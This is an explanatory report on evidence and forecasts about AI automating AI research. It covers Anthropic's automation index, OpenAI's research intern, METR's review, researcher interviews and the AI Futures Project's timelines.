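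The 45-fold increase also doesn't mean that engineers get 45 times as much done. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares engineers who use AI with engineers who work much faster than normal without it. The faster engineers would write less code, because writing it by hand would still take far more effort than having AI write it, and they would spend more of their extra time on other work. When code takes less effort to produce, people use much more of it, including for jobs that weren't worth the trouble before, so the amount of code grows much faster than its value.

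### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which it calls a prototype. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

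Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work. None of the work reached AL5, the level at which Claude would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution by itself. When Claude "leads", a person still chooses the task and supervises the work. For example, if a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run failed and then checks the answer, the work would probably count as led by Claude.

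Anthropic calculated the index by having its own models rate its work from internal records, including Slack messages. A model might rate the work of a closely related model too generously. Some of the human contribution also leaves few records, for example when two researchers drop a bad idea over lunch. Both problems would make AI's share look too high. But they probably affected the February figure too, so they can't easily explain such a large increase.

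The work may still have changed less than the increase suggests. A task moves from AL3 to AL4 when a person can give one broad instruction instead of many narrow ones. If a new model makes this possible for hundreds of similar tasks at once, the index jumps, even if researchers save only a little time on each.

The index also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Suppose the shares refer to working time. If Claude instantly did the 26% it "leads" and gave no other help, Amdahl's law would make research about 1.35 times as fast. If it also halved the time needed for the roughly 64% on which it collaborates, research would go about 2.4 times as fast. Most of the speed-up in this example comes from the collaborative work, although the share Claude leads gets most of the attention.

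### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

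OpenAI reports that at the start of the year its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, made only modest use of them. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth a day. Until June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people in the research organisation. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked.

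OpenAI also measured how often the agents succeeded. An AI classifier estimated how long each task that researchers had given them would have taken a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This shows that agents still need people, but not how much work the people do, because an intervention could be a one-line reminder or an idea that the project depended on.

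OpenAI set this goal, defined it and judged that it had met it. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so an intern that only occasionally finishes a three-day task might still qualify. The researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, so success rates could have risen during the year because the researchers learned what agents are good at, even if the agents hadn't improved.

The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. His reading is compatible with OpenAI's figures if agents are succeeding more often at the jobs researchers choose to give them but making little progress on the hardest problems. Chan and colleagues note in their September paper on an intelligence explosion that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers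 can complete in hours or days.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using another Epoch AI scheme that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output in every category grew between January and August. Writing code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs have since grown notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share. Counting words understates planning, because choosing an experiment takes far fewer words than programming one, but the result is consistent with OpenAI's account that people still choose the direction.

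### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that the company meets when AI's contribution to research doubles the rate at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. The company wrote in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the technical report that accompanies a new model), dated 9 November, it wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it filed a second amendment announcing that it had met the threshold.

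Zinner points out that the system card and the filing can both be right. The system card is about one model. Anthropic based its determination in the filing on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and states that it did not rely on observations of current models. The announcement is therefore mainly a forecast, but it is still significant because Anthropic knows more about its unreleased models than anyone else does.

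METR's October assessment of Anthropic gives a rough independent check. If the company's progress has sped up 1.9-fold and AI caused about 80% of the increase, as METR tentatively estimated, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, slightly less than double. Applying the same 80% to METR's confidence interval gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4, so AI may already have doubled the pace.

AI's contribution to a laboratory's progress is hard to separate from other causes. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April, the upward trend in its models' scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index became steeper. Anthropic attributed the change to advances by human researchers, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on that model's system card. The model's score was less certain because most benchmarks were too easy for it, according to the notes. *Over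 eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months and asked whether a faster trend was beginning. A single release can't show whether it was, since one good idea could produce the same jump.

Even a clear doubling would not show that an intelligence explosion had begun, because the loop might still not meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition for sustaining itself.

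### Why output can rise much faster than progress

Anthropic's engineers produce 45 times as much code as in 2024, while its models improve about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. This is partly because a laboratory still has to turn code into a working experiment, the experiment into a finding and the finding into a better model. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap between coding and output outside the AI laboratories. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads are a poor guide to research, however, because they depend on what customers want.

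People's attention is one limit on automation at Anthropic. Anthropic economists and outside researchers studied internal data and interviewed 17 employees for a report on how AI has changed the company's work and hiring. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* relays their finding that engineers submit about five times as many code changes as they did six months earlier, along with the warning that more code isn't necessarily better. One engineer described facing "an army of Claudes" that all needed attention.

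The agents working directly with employees now work six hours for every hour their human users work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that these agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Those waits would shorten if a model needed fewer instructions, but not if it only wrote code twice as fast. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

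Computing power is another limit. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company points out that its supply of compute had also grown a lot. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because the model might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. In the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, the compute used by models of that class fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers made up about 85% of the drop by running other models on the chips. They evidently had plenty of experiments waiting, which suggests that chips were scarce. If so, agents that propose and program still more experiments will add less to progress than their activity implies.

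OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time and to limit future progress. Fewer of its researchers already attend the sessions where other teams help them fix their experiments, and one team has stopped holding its sessions. AI seems to have removed this obstacle, so researchers can spend the time they save on those that remain.

### Late effects and the newest systems

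It may be too early to judge the effect of this automation from the models released by the autumn. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February and 26% in August, so most of the work behind those models was done at lower levels of automation. Researchers also have to develop a model's methods before its months-long training run starts. According to the notes on Mythos Preview's system card, the slope of the capability index reflects the work that went into building a model and does not measure what that model will contribute once researchers use it.

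Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic draws a similar conclusion in its filing. Anthropic's data on progress arrive late, so the company might detect a significant acceleration only after it has happened. Past progress may therefore be a poor guide to the newest systems. According to Chan and colleagues, the productivity gains from these systems are probably approaching the level needed to trigger an intelligence explosion.

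This reply is reasonable for 2026, but its supporters could make it again every year. It is useful only if they also say when the effects will appear. If the automation of August 2026 matters as much as they think, models released in the first half of 2027 should improve noticeably faster than compute and staff alone would explain. If AI leads half of the research by then and the pace hasn't changed, lag will be a much less convincing explanation than bottlenecks.

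Anthropic may also decide not to automate all of its research. It does not expect that it could safely use Claude to build successive generations of frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if this becomes technically possible. If it keeps to that position, an intelligence explosion at Anthropic could start only through partial automation.

### What would reveal an early start

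In their March paper, Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 indicators of automation and its effects, and recommend using them in combination because each has weaknesses. The most direct measure of pace is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. A large and sustained increase in this rate would suggest that automation was speeding up progress. But a new idea from a human researcher could also cause it, so the other indicators are needed to determine whether people or AI systems were doing the work.

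Laboratories could measure how far AI has automated their research with a controlled trial in which AI systems, people and mixed teams all attempt the same research tasks. If AI alone did as well as the mixed teams, the people would no longer be adding anything to those tasks. Such trials are expensive because laboratories would have to recruit experts, and the result depends on how good the experts are. Software that records how researchers divide their time would be cheaper and would show which parts of the work still need people, but it raises privacy problems.

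The paper also suggests a survey each time a company makes a major research decision, such as which research agenda to prioritise or which large training run to start, to find out how much AI contributed. This indicator matters a lot for judging whether an intelligence explosion could begin before human-level AI, because Anthropic and OpenAI both still describe choosing the direction of research as human work. A list of what AI may do without approval would help for the same reason.

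Another indicator is compute's share of all spending on AI R&D, which should rise as AI replaces labour. Anthropic has published a loosely related comparison. Since April 2026, its employees' use of Claude has been worth more than its monthly staff costs, excluding payment in shares. But Anthropic values that use at the prices customers pay, which may be far above what the computing costs the company. Compute's share also rises when a laboratory trains bigger models, so a rise may not mean that AI is replacing labour.

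Outsiders can estimate some of these figures from public sources, including the number of researchers and how laboratories divide their compute. But only the laboratories have the figures on internal efficiency and spending that Cunningham and colleagues most want. Companies also have reasons to publish strong results and leave out weak ones. For the more sensitive figures, the March paper suggests confidential reports to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

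METR, an outside organization with special access, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, and found the evidence thin. The model had already reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. Anthropic had also surveyed employees who used the model, but METR found that one of them had never directly answered whether the model could soon replace a junior colleague.

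*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that companies have not proposed any level of these automation measures at which they would limit the work. Better figures would therefore not settle what to do. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. Those evaluators could rate a sample of the work records themselves and compare their ratings with Claude's.

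## What researchers and forecasters expect to come first

Past data can't settle whether AI will take over AI research before it reaches human level elsewhere, so people also turn to expert judgement. Researchers at AI companies may have used unreleased models, which makes their opinions useful, but they may also own shares in those companies, which could bias them. A forecast's value also depends on exactly what the forecaster was asked.

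### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They had invited 182. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

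Seventeen of the 25 people interviewed described much the same path, in which AI first helps with programming, then does parts of the research by itself, and eventually runs whole research projects. One company researcher said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine learning research and development). The feedback-first route requires roughly this sequence, but the interviewers never asked whether it would finish before human-level AI arrives. They asked everyone about *AI 2027*, a scenario with the same sequence, and described it to those who hadn't read it, so the answers aren't fully independent of that forecast.

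Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though people can rank a risk that highly while thinking it unlikely. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 cited technical limits as a reason to doubt that growth would be explosive. At least two of those 16 worked or had worked at a frontier company. Eleven interviewees mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

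Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often thought it would require conceptual breakthroughs. The company researchers may know more, and one said that people inside the laboratories had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. But people who believe in rapid progress also tend to leave universities for these companies, which need to impress investors. Academics face their own pressures, and one said that anyone who brings up the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

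The researchers also named milestones that would change their minds. Better coding was the most common, and some suggested a time horizon of 40 hours. A professor wanted to see AI write 10,000 lines of code without an error. A PhD student wanted it to propose a new post-training method and show that it works on a large model, and expected such contributions within one or two years. Hardly any of the milestones require AI to be good at work outside research and programming. However, a start-up founder thought rapid acceleration would become more likely as AI's abilities became more even, since a model with serious weaknesses could get stuck on them. That is a reason to expect AI to come close to human level before an intelligence explosion begins.

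The percentages can't be generalized to the whole profession. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who didn't take the subject seriously had little reason to spend an hour discussing it.

### From automated coder to automated researcher

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest forecast of the feedback-first route. It describes one possible future in detail and was published by the AI Futures Project, a research group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In this scenario, coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, which causes an intelligence explosion that "plows through the human level" (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*).

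The group now tracks several milestones, which its model places in a fixed order.

| Milestone | Definition | Recent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Median of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Eli Lifland), as of April 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, as of November 2026 |
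| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028, as of November 2026 |

The November forecasts replace the April dates, since the group doesn't expect an automated researcher before an automated coder. Programming comes first because AI is already good at it, while people are still needed for their research taste. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi explains the argument that once AI matches people's research taste too, a company can set the automated researchers to work on better AI, and they soon produce systems that can do all other white-collar work.

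Part of this order is true by definition. An AI that rivals top experts at virtually everything can also do AI research, so it could hardly arrive before an automated researcher. The prediction is that the automated researcher will arrive while AI is still weaker in other fields, and that its work will then produce the broader system.

The last milestone is also a higher standard than human-level AI. A system that matched an ordinary skilled person in nearly every profession, but not the best AI researchers, would be human-level without having reached the second milestone. In this sequence, then, AI research speeds up before AI rivals top experts, but human-level AI could come before or after the superhuman researcher.

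### How the group arrives at its dates

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. It starts from "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the uplift was 2. He expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and guessed that full automation corresponded to an uplift of about 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. On these numbers, the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

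The result depends heavily on the starting value. If AI already made engineers four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff estimated in the spring, the same calculation gives 13 months. A speedup of 1.04 times, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, gives almost four years. The group also made forecasts from revenue and from METR's time horizons, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found the agreement encouraging, but he had guessed the inputs to all three.

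METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the group's forecasts sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that METR's figures imply. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this much acceleration by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. Brendan Halstead had given only a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. By November, he and his co-authors all expected the more demanding superhuman researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much.

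In their calculations, the median date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold acceleration. The date moves back if those futures must also match a lower estimate of 1.2 for May. Extending the growth in Anthropic staff's self-reported productivity gives mid-2028, and most of the other methods give the second half of 2027.

Nearly all of these methods rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's figures about itself, so they are less independent than they look. The productivity figures are especially doubtful. The Indian Express reports that staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. Progress has not sped up by anywhere near that much, so either those staff overestimate AI's help or other parts of the research hold them back.

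Even forecasts that look precisely calculated depend partly on judgement. Lifland and Kokotajlo had different dates for the automated coder, and according to the AI Futures Project, Lifland guessed that the biggest reason, apart from the model's explicit inputs, was "a pure vibes-level difference".

### Forecasts from people building the technology

In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a chance of about 60% that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. He doesn't think AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but he doubts that it needs to, since most progress comes from routine engineering. He gave a lower estimate of 30% for 2027 because he thinks some creativity is still required.

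If no model can do this by the end of 2028, Clark says he will conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent something to overcome it. His forecast could come true without an intelligence explosion, for example if each successor were only slightly better and took just as long to train.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but hasn't said how likely it is to meet that target. The company says it met its previous target, an automated research intern, on time, but this is only its own judgement. Lermen (2026) cites both Clark and OpenAI in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, and warns readers to consider the context of statements from commercial laboratories. Forecasts of rapid automation can help these companies raise money.

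People with a financial interest in self-improving AI don't always predict that it will arrive early. The computer scientist Jeff Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that has raised more than $650 million to build it. In July 2026 he put the chance of having such AI within two years at only about 10%, and within five years at 50%, according to *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026). The article doesn't give his exact definition, so he may have a more demanding kind of self-improvement in mind than Clark does.

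### Why these dates can't simply be compared

Forecasts of AGI tend to be later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a survey of a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting events. The median expert forecast AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Compared with OpenAI's target, these dates might suggest that AI research will be automated some twenty years before AGI.

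That subtraction is wrong because it combines OpenAI's optimism about automated AI research with the caution of the institute's experts about AGI. Those experts might also expect automated AI research to take decades. They also set a high bar for AGI, which must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert put an 80% chance on most of the panel agreeing by then that AGI exists. Someone who held the median view on both questions would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, half of the 80%, so their unconditional median would be later than 2050.

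Forecasts of AGI on the website Metaculus differ by about four years depending on the definition. In July 2026, the site's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog gave the site's AGI date as of 4 September as February 2033. A laboratory could automate its research in 2030, after the forecast date for weakly general AI but before the one for the first general AI system.

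Even one person's medians don't reveal which event that person expects first. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

| Future | AI research automated | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2027 |
| B | 2030 | 2032 |
| C | 2040 | 2035 |

This forecaster's median date is 2030 for automated research and 2032 for AGI. But AGI comes first in two of the three futures, so the forecaster thinks AGI is twice as likely to come first as automated research. Median dates therefore don't show which event people expect first. A survey has to ask the same people about both events and ask directly which will come first. The AI Futures Project's model avoids this problem because each simulated future contains a date for every milestone.

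### Reasons to expect a later or weaker acceleration

Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Schlak in June that such improvement still depends on people. A truly self-improving system could be told to develop a superintelligence and work out the smaller tasks itself, but people still choose which part of the code AI should improve. Yang also thinks AI isn't good enough at judging its own results. If it can't tell a good change from a bad one, the loop may stop after the first round. Yang was about to join OpenAI, so he had no obvious interest in playing down the technology. His argument is strong against a loop without people, but weaker against one in which researchers check the results.

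The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber believes models will overcome these barriers, but he expects the real leap to begin only when AI can handle the physical world as well as a person can and robots can build more robots. His forecast is closer to the direct route, even though he expects enormous growth eventually.

After the November updates, thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

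Warnings from AI safety researchers provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it automates AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR says that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the community is small (Christiano and Cotra are married) and that METR's report was the most influential new evidence. The report's key evidence was redacted. One sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

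### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought a reader in 2025 could have mistaken it for a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the years between. Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

The dates in *AI 2027* matched Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, Lifland explained on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and to the end of 2029 by that August. The group later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were later. A supporting paper, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), claimed only a substantial chance of superhuman coders by 2027, and Lifland lengthened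 his estimates a month later after criticism.

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group expected partial automation to speed up research less. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier, citing faster growth in METR's time horizons and the sudden usefulness of coding agents. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Neither revision changed the order in which the group expected events to happen.

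In the spring of 2026 the group also judged that the world was moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and in August it raised the estimate to 70–90%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group estimated that AI's speed-up of research, which the feedback-first route depends on, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. In November it concluded that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that reversal probably reflects faster progress, but some reflects METR's access to models and records that the group had not seen.

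Forecasters who expected slower progress also made mistakes. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Doing well on benchmarks is only part of what AGI requires, so these results weaken the case for the panel's AGI date of 2050 but don't show what the right date is.

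In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster says he misjudged how uneven AI's abilities would be. He had expected time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they now seem to be about 20 times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, time horizons are a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. AI can therefore be far ahead in the parts of research that a computer can score while still struggling with ordinary work at the same company.

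Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is close to its deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction but considers it unlikely to come true. The post also says Anthropic should have predicted intermediate steps so that people could test its forecast earlier.
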